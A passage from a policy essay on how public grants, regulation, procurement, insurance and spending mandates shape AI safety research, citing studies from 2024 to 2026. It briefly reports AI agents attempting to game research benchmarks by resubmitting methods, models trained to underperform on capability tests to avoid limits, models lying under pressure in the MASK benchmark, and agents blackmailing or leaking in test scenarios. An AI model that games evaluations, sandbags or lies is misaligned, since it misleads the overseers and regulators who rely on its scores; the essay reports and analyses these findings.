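Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The contest was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The difference in price, about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher, is harder to dismiss. At those rates, the largest Challenge Fund award would buy about 1,800 hours of a researcher's time, roughly one working year, or 67,000 hours of an agent's, before GPU costs.

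This weakens the argument that public money is too small, at least for failures that somebody can already measure. A university could repeat most of the study, since the models and code are public. But developers can buy far more of the same hours, and can use their agents for capability work too. The grant money would also go back to whichever company sells the agents. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days. Testing a fix would then take many long runs, so the cost of computing would matter again.

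Agents do not seem to widen the choice of techniques by themselves. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. When they made the agents submit only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method did much better on the behavioural audit for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. Human researchers' ideas scored no higher for novelty, and agents that started from them did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

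Someone also has to decide which questions the agents should work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The results cover the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers had a clear preference and strong confidence in it. Another researcher would agree with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing.

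In the same experiment, agreement between researchers was only 53% before they discussed the pairs. Discussion and the confidence filter together raised it to 68%, and dropping pairs with similar scores accounted for the rest of the improvement. Fast-grant schemes that skip most of the usual review might therefore lose useful discussion, although researchers who agree with one another can still be wrong.

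*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests the same about research more generally. It compared over 90,000 AI-written proposals in four research areas with papers that human researchers later published in 2026. In blind review, the proposals trailed the papers most on expected success, and proposals with ideas not found in any human paper did worst. An agent's unusual idea was more likely to be weak than to be a good idea that researchers had missed.

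Cheap automated research can also be wrong in ways nobody notices. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many alignment tasks are too vague for people to check reliably. Automated work on them could contain systematic errors that both humans and agents miss, leaving a developer confident in a model that is not aligned. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The monitors caught these attempts, but the benchmarks had known rules.

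Automation is making it cheap to run experiments on known failures, so a small public budget should instead pay for the work that agents still need people to do. People have to find failures that nobody has measured, build the benchmarks and check the results, and a £200,000 grant can pay for a useful amount of that.

### Where small sums still count

The argument that public money is too small compares a grant with everything a developer spends, but for a neglected question it is more relevant to compare the grant with total spending on that question. If a developer spends nothing on a test that a regulator could use against it, a $10m programme may be most of the world's funding for that work.

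O'Brien and colleagues' advice depends on the size of the budget. With less than $10m and up to two years, they would fund independent tests for dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI systems, and testbeds for groups of interacting agents. The argument that public money is too small is a good one against a small grant for supply-chain security, which they would leave to a coordinated programme lasting two to five years. They also warn that funders without a list of priorities may back the most visible laboratories and the prevailing approaches. A small grant for either would add little to what companies already spend.

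Access to the leading models depends partly on negotiation. The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, which shows that a public body can get access. Kraprayoon proposes a consortium to which companies would contribute model access, among other things, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend that governments subsidise researchers' access to frontier models. A university group with £200,000 has little to offer Anthropic, so a funder would do better to negotiate once for all its grantees. But if the agreement lets a company withdraw access whenever it likes, researchers may avoid questions the company doesn't want them to ask.

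A government could also ask developers for computing. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies that make AI models or chips promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to let independent auditors assess their controls. Gan points out that the accord does not specify an amount of computing for safety research. Auditors would struggle to check a promise of a specific amount today, because Anthropic plans its computing as a single pool and does not account for it by individual workload.

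## The case that rules, purchasing and liability do more than grants

The accord of September 2026 lets its signatories decide how much safety research to do and which techniques to use. Some people think that freedom is a bigger problem than any shortage of grants. They argue that safety techniques appear when somebody has to use them, and that grants mostly produce papers when nobody has to use the results. A university group can publish a better test for deception, but a developer in a hurry to release a model may not run it unless a regulator, customer or insurer asks. Sulphur dioxide scrubbers and aircraft wind-shear detection both spread under rules that gave companies a reason to install them.

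A grant reduces what a developer spends on a safety technique, while a rule penalizes developers that go without it. In the earlier example of a $10m technique, a grant of slightly more than $6m was enough for one of the five developers to go ahead. A rule that threatens the developer with slightly more than $6m in fines or lost contracts has the same effect, at little cost to taxpayers. But the rule applies to all five developers, and if they refuse to share, they may spend $50m on five versions of the same technique.

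### An old dispute about where inventions come from

Vannevar Bush's *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a 1945 report to the US president, presented basic research as the source of new products and asked the government to pay for it. Jacob Schmookler argued nearly the reverse in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). He counted patents in industries such as railways and found that inventors tended to patent more equipment for an industry after it invested more in equipment.

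Two American government studies of the 1960s reached opposite conclusions about how much innovation owes to undirected research. The Defense Department's Project Hindsight traced the advances behind a set of weapons and credited almost none of them to undirected basic research. The NSF's TRACES study followed five civilian innovations further back and credited about 70% of the key events to research not aimed at a particular product. In 1979, David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg reviewed the case that demand drives innovation and complained that many studies defined demand so loosely that any successful invention would count as a response to it.

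Energy prices offer a cleaner test, because inventors do not control them. When energy prices were stable, innovation made air conditioners cheaper, and after the oil price rises it made them more efficient. Patents for energy-saving inventions between 1970 and 1994 also responded to energy prices. The review *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* calls the evidence for such responses ample. It is good evidence that demand can steer engineers among problems they know how to approach, but it does not show that demand can produce a scientific breakthrough.

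### Why research follows the larger market

The standard model of how policy redirects research comes from Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. An economy makes goods from a clean input and a dirty one, such as wind power and coal. A fixed number of scientists each choose which input to work on. A scientist who succeeds improves a machine for producing that input and earns a monopoly profit from it for one period. Scientists therefore compare expected profits:

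clean profit ÷ dirty profit = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

The subscript c stands for clean and d for dirty, η is the chance of success, p the price of the input, L the number of workers producing it and A the quality of the existing machines. The constant α is the share of income spent on machines, one third in the paper's numerical example. The price term favours the more backward input, which is scarcer and so more expensive. More workers mean a larger market for new machines. Quality matters because each invention improves on the last.

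If buyers can easily switch between clean and dirty inputs, most workers go where the machines are better, and market size and quality together outweigh price in determining what scientists work on. Dirty machines start out better, so every scientist works on them, which widens their lead. Without intervention, research never switches to clean machines and the economy ends in environmental disaster.

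A research subsidy raises the profit from clean inventions. Suppose clean machines are half as good as dirty ones, both kinds of research are equally likely to succeed, and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch inputs when relative prices change, is 3. Clean research then pays roughly 40% as much as dirty research, and a subsidy of about 160% moves every scientist to clean research. Clean machines improve by 2% a year in the paper's example, so they would catch up in about 35 years. After that, profit alone would keep scientists in clean research, and the government could end the subsidy.

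The research subsidy does not stop anybody burning coal in the meantime, so Acemoglu and colleagues add a carbon tax. A tax could also redirect research by shrinking the market for dirty machines, but it would have to be far higher. In one of their examples, a government without a research subsidy has to start with a carbon tax 40 times as high, which reduces current consumption. This result counts against replacing grants with rules, because the subsidy does most of the redirecting and the tax can stay small.

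### What carries over to AI

Parts of the model fit AI well. Companies direct much of their research towards profit, researchers build on earlier work, and safety and capability teams recruit from the same limited pool of people. Delay is harmful in the model because the neglected field falls further behind, and the same could easily happen to a neglected safety technique.

The assumption about substitution fits AI safety badly because most safety techniques are added to an existing model, whereas wind power can replace coal. Adversarial training makes a model harder to misuse, and monitoring tracks its behavior, but neither can replace the model. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a similar case, in which scientists either make machines more productive or reduce the pollution from existing ones. In that case, subsidies can still redirect research, but they have to be permanent. By analogy,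 a government could not fund adversarial robustness for five years and expect the market to take over. AI systems that are safe by design might be an exception if they became capable enough to replace today's models.

Some inventions have no private market. In the model, nobody does unsubsidised research on cleaning up pollution for everyone, because the result is a pure public good. A test that is useful mainly to regulators is close to being one too.

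The model also treats clean and dirty research as separate, so better coal plants do nothing for wind power. In AI, more capable systems can help with safety research, which can in turn make systems more capable. A government subsidy for "safety" could therefore fund a good deal of capability research.

AI also lacks a standard unit of harm to tax, comparable to the tonne of carbon. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a tax could shift companies towards less harmful activities, but lists among the objections that AI is hard to define and to link to particular harms. A tax on computing would be easy to collect, but it would fall equally on safety research and on training a dangerous model.

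### Purchasing conditions

A large customer can create demand for safety evidence without a new law by refusing to buy AI that lacks it. The US Defense Department tried this for computer security with its Orange Book in the 1980s. For AI, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, including testing before deployment. An agency that must test a system has good reason to ask the supplier for evidence.

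A buyer's influence is limited to what it buys. A hospital will ask whether a model reads scans correctly, but has little reason to ask whether the same model could help someone build a weapon. The supplier may also be a small company that has adapted another developer's model, so the effect of a purchasing condition depends on which of them has to meet it.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a safety rule that binds only the company building an application, and not the developer of the underlying model, can reduce safety. Suppose the developer brings the model to a safety level of 1.0 and the application company adds 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The government then requires applications to reach 1.2. Because the application company must make up any shortfall, the developer can cut its contribution to about 0.1, just enough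 to keep the application company in business (these numbers assume a fixed split of revenue). The final product meets the requirement but is less safe than before, at 1.2 instead of 1.5. In the paper's model, suitable minimum standards for both companies prevent this and can leave both better off.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes different costs and adds competition between the application companies, and the backfiring effect disappears. In one example, travel agencies use chatbots that might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies would together gain from paying the developer for a safer model, but each negotiates separately, so the developer may invest too little. Minimum standards, audits, fines and subsidies can all raise safety investment. Standards, audits and fines reduce profits and may slow adoption, while subsidies raise profits at public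 expense.

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. More importantly for which techniques get developed, a company in this model becomes safer by collecting more data for training methods it already has. The results therefore cover how much companies use existing techniques, and cannot show that a fine would lead anyone to invent a new one.

### Insurance that pays for research

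The joint insurer that Trout proposes depends on the details of the law that creates it. If the law applied to many companies and everyday accidents, with around $100m of cover per company, insurers would probably compete for customers and wait to learn the risks from claims. They would have little reason to pay for research that their rivals could copy. The largest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, and little would change.

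Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2bn of cover against named catastrophes, and would ban captive insurers. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to provide much more than $500m, and the plan relies on that refusal to make developers form a mutual insurer. If they failed to agree, the government could force insurance companies into a joint pool, which would charge more and probably do less research. Either body would be the only insurer in its market, so no rivals could benefit from its research.

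Insurance could raise large sums for research. Trout expects, from conversations with insurers, premiums of 6% to 10% for cover of a few hundred million dollars. If the 6% rate also applied to $2bn of cover, each developer would pay $120m a year. Five developers would pay $600m, and if the insurer spent a tenth of that on research, it would spend $60m, three-quarters of the British institute's basic budget. But a mutual should charge less, and the proposal doesn't set the share that goes to research.

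Liability law also affects whether insurers have reason to fund safety research. Under a negligence rule, courts in practice compare a company's precautions with those of its industry. A sole insurer then has reason to bring careless developers up to the usual standard, but less reason to fund research that would raise the standard and expose all its customers to new claims. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was, removes this problem. Pricing is harder to fix because nobody has loss data for AI catastrophes, so premiums may reflect a developer's size more than its safety work. An insurer can still refuse cover to a developer that lacks a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers do with customers that lack multi-factor authentication.

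### Minimum spending on safety

A government could also require companies to spend money on safety. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their budgets to assessing and reducing risks. Gan describes the target as a third of AI research budgets for safety and "ethical use", which is broad enough to include a lot of ordinary compliance work.

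Voluntary pledges can also shrink over time. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing it had secured to date, spread over four years. A fixed amount like this becomes a smaller share of a company's computing as the total grows.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a law requiring developers to give a minimum share of their computing to safety research, starting at about 5% and rising to perhaps 25% as the company grows. Developers could instead donate the computing to non-profit groups. At Anthropic's spending in the second quarter of 2026, 25% would be $1.4bn a quarter, enough to cover the British institute's basic budget for more than 17 years.

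A rule requiring developers to set aside computing for safety research needs a way to tell that research from capability research, which AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find very difficult. Developers would therefore have to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used the computing for capability research would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its rivals, so spillovers would help enforce the rule. But developers might also keep their best models and methods out of the safety experiments to keep them secret, which would make the results less useful.

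A more cautious proposal from IFP, a Washington think tank, would shift resources towards safety research or wider use of AI only after automated AI research crossed a defined risk threshold. This would avoid a permanent shift of resources but leave less time for research that takes years.

A minimum spending requirement guarantees funding for research, but not that anyone will use the results. In effect, the company has to give itself a grant, and it still chooses which techniques to study.

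### Rules in force in 2026

The EU's AI Act creates the clearest legal demand for assurance. Since August 2025 it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce systemic risks and keep the models secure. The European Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It does not prescribe a particular test, so the demand it creates depends largely on what each developer puts in its plan.

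US federal policy is less settled. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the White House issued an order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a draft bill. The order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see leading models before release. According to an October Lawfare analysis, the result was a licensing system in practice. This arrangement gives developers a reason to have safety evidence ready, but little guidance on which evidence will be enough.

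### When the technique does not exist

A rule cannot make companies use a technique that nobody has invented. The AI Act accounts for this by requiring evaluation methods "reflecting the state of the art", so its requirements grow as researchers improve the methods. If no test can reliably find a hidden goal in a model, companies legally required to look for one will report inconclusive results.

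Legislators can set a target beyond current technology and give companies time to reach it. In 1970 the US Congress demanded a 90% cut in several car emissions within about five years. Carmakers won some delay, but most fitted catalytic converters to their 1975 models. However, engineers already understood the basic chemistry and could measure what came out of the exhaust, while alignment researchers have nothing as reliable to measure.

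Companies may also choose the cheapest way to comply. This is good if the method works, but wasteful or dangerous if it only satisfies the inspector. A company might pay a tax and carry on as before, or train a model to underperform on tests where a high score would trigger stricter limits. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance, but they would need access to the company's models and training records.

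The case for grants is strongest for techniques that still need basic research, and much weaker when a working test exists but developers ignore it. A government that wants to require a reliable test for deception in 2029 has to pay researchers to work on it now. If it announced the requirement early, those researchers would know what the test must measure, and developers would have a reason to let them try it on real models.

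## The case that public money can favour the wrong techniques

Announcing in 2026 what developers must prove by 2029 helps only if the government has picked the right thing to prove. Grants can also favour the wrong techniques. An agency may pay for the techniques that its own staff need, or for the ones that companies suggest. It may fund work as safety research that mostly makes models more powerful. A new government may also change the funding priorities before a doctoral student finishes a thesis.

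### Sponsors fund their own needs

A defence department wants AI that works in a war. It will pay for image recognition that an enemy cannot fool by altering a few pixels, and a hospital could use the same technique to protect the model that analyses its scans. The department has much less reason to pay for a test of whether a chatbot flatters vulnerable users.

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, looked for this kind of steering in 7,187 documents from US Defense Department funding calls issued between 2007 and 2023. They chose which calls to read closely using keyword search, a program that grouped repeated calls and a statistical model of topics. Even calls for basic research, which is supposed to have no particular application, pushed applicants towards military uses. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, for example, invited "blue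 sky" research that would also relate to "long-term national security needs".

The fellowship's neuroscience topic shows how a sponsor's interests can change what a research topic covers. In 2016 it covered helping soldiers cope with lost sleep and too much information, and using brain–machine interfaces to aid recovery from brain injuries. In later years it mostly covered the brain as a source of ideas for AI, and the interfaces were meant to connect soldiers to AI systems.

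This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Widder and colleagues are openly critical of military funding, and they chose funding calls to illustrate an argument, not to measure how common the steering is. They also didn't study awards, and a professor can mention the battlefield in her proposal and then do the same mathematics she would have done anyway.

Military and public needs also overlap a good deal. Calls for proposals from 2017 and 2018 criticised deep learning's "crippling fragility", and several barred its use. A 2020 call on adversarial machine learning noted that tiny changes in conditions could make deep learning fail. Assurance researchers worry about the same weaknesses in civilian systems. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 set out what national security agencies should require of the AI they adopt. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced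 Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which most alignment researchers would want of any model.

Civilian sponsors leave gaps too. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20m call for research on AI safety, excluded work on securing systems against adversaries. A specialist in adversarial robustness would have had to apply elsewhere, perhaps to a defence agency. Several sponsors with different needs will probably cover more of the subject than any one of them, provided they share what they learn, which is not guaranteed. An executive order of June 2026 directed the National Security Agency and others to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, but a hospital or university cannot use a classified test.

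One sign of sponsor bias in assurance research would be scientists who won defence grants dropping their work on harms to the public while similar scientists who narrowly missed getting a grant continued theirs. A cruder sign would be a growing number of publicly funded techniques that nobody had tried outside a military setting.

### Companies that help set the agenda

Officials who want to fund useful research on frontier models have to ask the companies that build them what goes wrong, and the companies can then recommend problems they would like someone else to solve. Companies can also influence the choice by refusing access to their models when they dislike the question, or by helping to pay for the programme. OpenAI's £5.6m, for example, is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding.

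The terms of access can also limit what the public learns. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

There is little direct evidence that companies have distorted a public research agenda. Widder and colleagues argue that influence runs in both directions, with military priorities partly following what academic and commercial laboratories promise. New techniques tended to appear in the funding calls shortly after they became prominent in academic research. The 2020 call on adversarial machine learning also cited the "success of autonomous cars on US roads", although no such car had then got beyond trials in narrowly defined conditions. The claim seems to reflect commercial optimism, but it does not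 show that any company tried to influence the call.

Funders also need advice from companies, because without it a university group might spend three years on a method that cannot run on a large model. A problem that a company suggests can still be worth funding. But the grant is wasted if the company would have paid for the work itself, and harmful if it displaces work the company does not want done.

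NSF's 2023 call contains one possible safeguard. It barred employees of the programme's two charitable co-funders, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. The same rule would stop a company from steering a joint programme's money towards its own projects, though the company could still influence the topic. NSF described its programme as building on the "joint goals" of all three funders, so the donors presumably had some say in the topic before anyone applied.

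An outsider could test for company influence by finding out who proposed each item on a programme's list of challenges, such as AI Forge's, and what happened to the rejected ones. If tests a regulator could use disappeared between the first draft and the final list, while problems that company staff were already working on survived, that would be good evidence that the companies had steered the programme.

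### Capability spillover

Some safety research makes AI systems more powerful. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the research area with the highest combined score was forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, and one respondent feared that this work could have that effect. If a method predicts when an ability will appear, regulators can use it to prepare, but developers may also use it to decide what to build next.

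Researchers can also present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Safetywashing* that grants encourage this, because scientists have a reason to describe their work as safety research when funders are looking for it. They measured whether common safety benchmarks could distinguish a safer model from a merely more capable one, but they offer no data on grant applications.

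They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions, and put every benchmark on the same scale. They then calculated the weighted sum of the 12 scores that best separated the models (the first principal component). This sum, the capability score, captured about 71% of the variation between models.

Next they ranked the models by capability score, ranked them again by their score on a safety benchmark, and compared the two orders. With n models and no ties, the rank correlation is

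ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 100% and opposite orders give −100%. If there were five models and only the top two changed places, the correlation would be 1 − 12/120, or 90%.

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capabilities that strongly is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

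| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising superhuman AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating social groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
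| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks in the study closely tracked capability. The choice of measure could matter as much as the subject being measured. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. One common measure of it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because its formula combines calibration with accuracy. Another had a correlation of only 20.1%.

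These figures are out of date, since the models date from 2024 or earlier. They show that more capable models score better on certain safety benchmarks, but not that research aimed at those benchmarks makes models more capable. For a funder, a high correlation mainly means that developers will raise the score anyway, so a grant adds little. Ren and colleagues likewise advise safety researchers to move to problems that will persist as models grow. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good, though, because one that scored models at random would also show a low correlation.

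Several of the same researchers then built a benchmark to separate honesty from knowledge, described in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). A model answers a factual question under neutral conditions and again under pressure to mislead, for instance while drafting a press statement. An answer under pressure that contradicts the model's neutral answers counts as a lie. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing used in training (a correlation of 87.3%), while honesty fell (−59.9%). Part of that fall may come from the scoring, because a model with no consistent belief about the answer cannot lie about it, which probably makes weaker models look more honest.

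Results for AI agents are less consistent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability with two knowledge tests. More capable models did better on retail customer-service tasks (a correlation of 60%) and worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−44% across 21 models). When the researchers added newer models, for a total of 40, the −44% correlation weakened to −16%. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −64% across seven models, disappeared with 18. Wang and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, but it gives good reason to be cautious about any correlation based on a couple of dozen models.

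They also found a benchmark on which a researcher could raise scores without making anything safer. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 out of 1, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested.

Even a sound benchmark may direct researchers to a narrow set of problems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, of which 170 test only for known risks with triggers chosen in advance and just two test for wholly unforeseen behaviour. An agency that rewards higher benchmark scores will therefore mostly fund work on known risks.

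Safety research is still distinct from capability research. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than growth in capability would predict. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports early evidence that more capable agents can be easier to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own. If so, developers cannot wait for more capable models to fix the problem. Some spillover into capability may even help, because a developer is more likely to adopt a safety technique that also improves its product.

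Funders can try to screen out the worst cases. More than a year before the *Safetywashing* study, NSF excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly by raising ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. Its reviewers had to judge this from the proposal alone, before any results existed. A funder could also check afterwards by applying the grantee's technique to a copy of a model, then testing the original and the copy for safety and capability. If techniques from assurance grants usually raised capability by about as much as safety, the fear of spillover would be justified.

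### Politics can move faster than a doctorate

Federal AI policy can change several times during an American doctorate in computer science, which often takes five years or more. A student who began one on AI safety in September 2023 would have been starting a fourth year in September 2026. In October 2023, President Biden signed an order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. In June 2026, Trump signed the order that set up the classified testing and also gave officials 30 days to identify grant money for research on detecting AI vulnerabilities. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from safety, such as giving AI human values, to security, such as protecting it from cyberattacks. In September 2026, Trump ordered the replacement of the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

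The June order relies on money that Congress had already approved, so new grants for vulnerability research will presumably mean less money for something else.

Britain also changed direction in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers who study biased decisions lost a possible sponsor. Alignment researchers, however, gained money when the institute later launched the Alignment Project.

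In April 2026, the administration removed every member of the board that oversees NSF, according to the Brennan Center's *The Cost of the Trump Administration’s Attacks on Research Funding* (2026). Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, reports that by mid-September NSF had made 6,200 grants in the fiscal year, compared with 8,600 by the same point a year earlier and over 10,000 in each of the four years before that. The money committed fell from $8.1bn to $6.3bn. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes the New York Times as reporting that NSF withheld about a fifth of its main research budget.

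Politicians and their staff also intervened in individual grant decisions. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes how DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, initiated cancellations of existing grants and the White House flagged others. NSF also slowed its grants to certain universities. Garisto (2026), in *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities*, could not establish why. The administration has also favoured topics of its own, and Quinn's *Vaccine Injuries, 5G Harms and More* (2026) gives examples from across the government.

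The NSF figures cover every science, and the administration likes AI, so assurance research may have lost less than the average. But the Brennan Center found that in 2025 NSF spent much of its budget paying more multi-year grants in full, and made fewer new ones. Full payment protects a grant's holder from next year's politics. This leaves a young field vulnerable, because it has few such holders and many people hoping for a first grant.

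Congress has resisted much of this. The administration asked it to cut NSF's budget by 57% for fiscal 2026, and it largely refused. The request for 2027 is a 55% cut. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) argues that the agency's standing collapsed within the executive branch while the congressional committees that set its budget kept defending it. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that in November NSF also backed away, for now, from a plan to bring its grantmaking into line with a White House proposal. NSF does not have to return this year's unspent money to the Treasury, so some of it may only be delayed, though a year's delay can still be long enough for a student to give up and take a job. AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reports that the nominee for NSF director has stalled in the Senate and that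 the acting head will leave at the end of the year.

Elected governments may change their priorities, and sometimes they should. Security research became more urgent once AI models could find serious flaws in widely used software. A funder that never changed course could have the opposite problem, lock-in, as happened with reactor designs. Britain's plan to fund its institute until 2029/30 is a reasonable compromise because it lasts about as long as a doctorate, although a new government could rewrite it.

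To find out whether politics had changed which techniques get developed, an evaluator would have to look at researchers' daily work, because project titles follow the official vocabulary. Signs of damage would include half-finished projects that scientists dropped for reasons unrelated to their results, and new students avoiding subjects such as formal verification, where a useful result may take longer than one government's term.

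## Whether researchers follow the money and whether companies then spend less

Governments can change the direction of research only if enough researchers respond to funding and companies do not cut their own spending by the same amount. For example, a student might avoid formal verification because its funding looks insecure, or a professor might take it up because a new call for proposals has opened. Economists have studied how both researchers and companies respond in medicine and defence, where agencies have kept grant records for decades, but there appears to be no comparable study of AI researchers.

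Agencies try to fund scientists who would have done well anyway, so comparing those who won grants with those who didn't is not enough to show the effect of the money. The best studies look for applicants who won or missed grants by luck, for example because one funder's budget ran out just before it reached a proposal and another's lasted slightly longer.

### The price of a new topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, often lets scientists propose their own topics. It also issues targeted calls, which typically set aside $2m to $3m for a narrow subject such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to switch to a new topic.

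He first needed to measure how far each scientist would have to move. He compared scientists' past papers with the objectives of each call, using a formula behind the National Library of Medicine's search for related articles:

similarity(a, b) = Σ wⱼ(a) × wⱼ(b)

The sum runs over every topic j. The weight wⱼ(a) is larger when document a mentions the topic often and when few other documents mention it. Two documents that often mention the Zika virus therefore score high, while two that both mention cells score very low.

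Myers then took about 20 million pairs, each made up of one scientist and one call, and checked whether the scientist had applied. Only about one pair in 1,800 led to an application. In simplified form, his model is

chance of applying = F(similarity) + G(money) + δ × (expected rivals) + other factors

F and G are the effects of similarity and money, and δ is negative because rivals make a call less attractive. A popular call attracts many applicants, which can make it look as if scientists enjoy competition. Myers therefore predicted the number of rivals for each call from the call's features and from how close other scientists' past work was to it. He could then compare the effects of money and similarity to find how much money it takes to get scientists to move to work less similar to their own.

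In the appendix to the published article, Myers estimates that expected NIH funding would have to increase fourfold for scientists to take on a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. His example is a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in the same animals would be a fairly close next project. Moving one standard deviation further away might mean working on a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, which most outsiders would consider a small change.

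The abstract of an early draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), equated the fourfold increase with an extra $1m a year. Before publication, Myers also gave a price of roughly $4m for a 30% change in a scientist's work, in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*. The published abstract has no dollar figure, so the fourfold estimate is safer to use. That estimate refers to expected funding, which is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder could offer better odds instead of larger grants.

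Scientists mostly apply for money to continue what they already do. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to a call had roughly 100 times as much effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile. NIH probably did not have to pay four times as much for targeted research because it mainly attracted people who were already close to the topic. Its targeted awards were about 8% larger than its ordinary ones within the same research area and year, and 12% to 22% larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist.

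Scientists who shifted toward the targeted topics did so only temporarily. Myers compared proposals of equal quality that had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the objectives of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. He suggests that a lasting change might take much larger sums. NIH may still have got good value while the effect lasted, since the published article estimates that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than offset the calls' extra cost.

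The fourfold estimate may reflect more than distance. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds. If scientists were avoiding those subjects because the work looked unpromising, part of the price would compensate them for taking it on.

### Changed proposals and changed research

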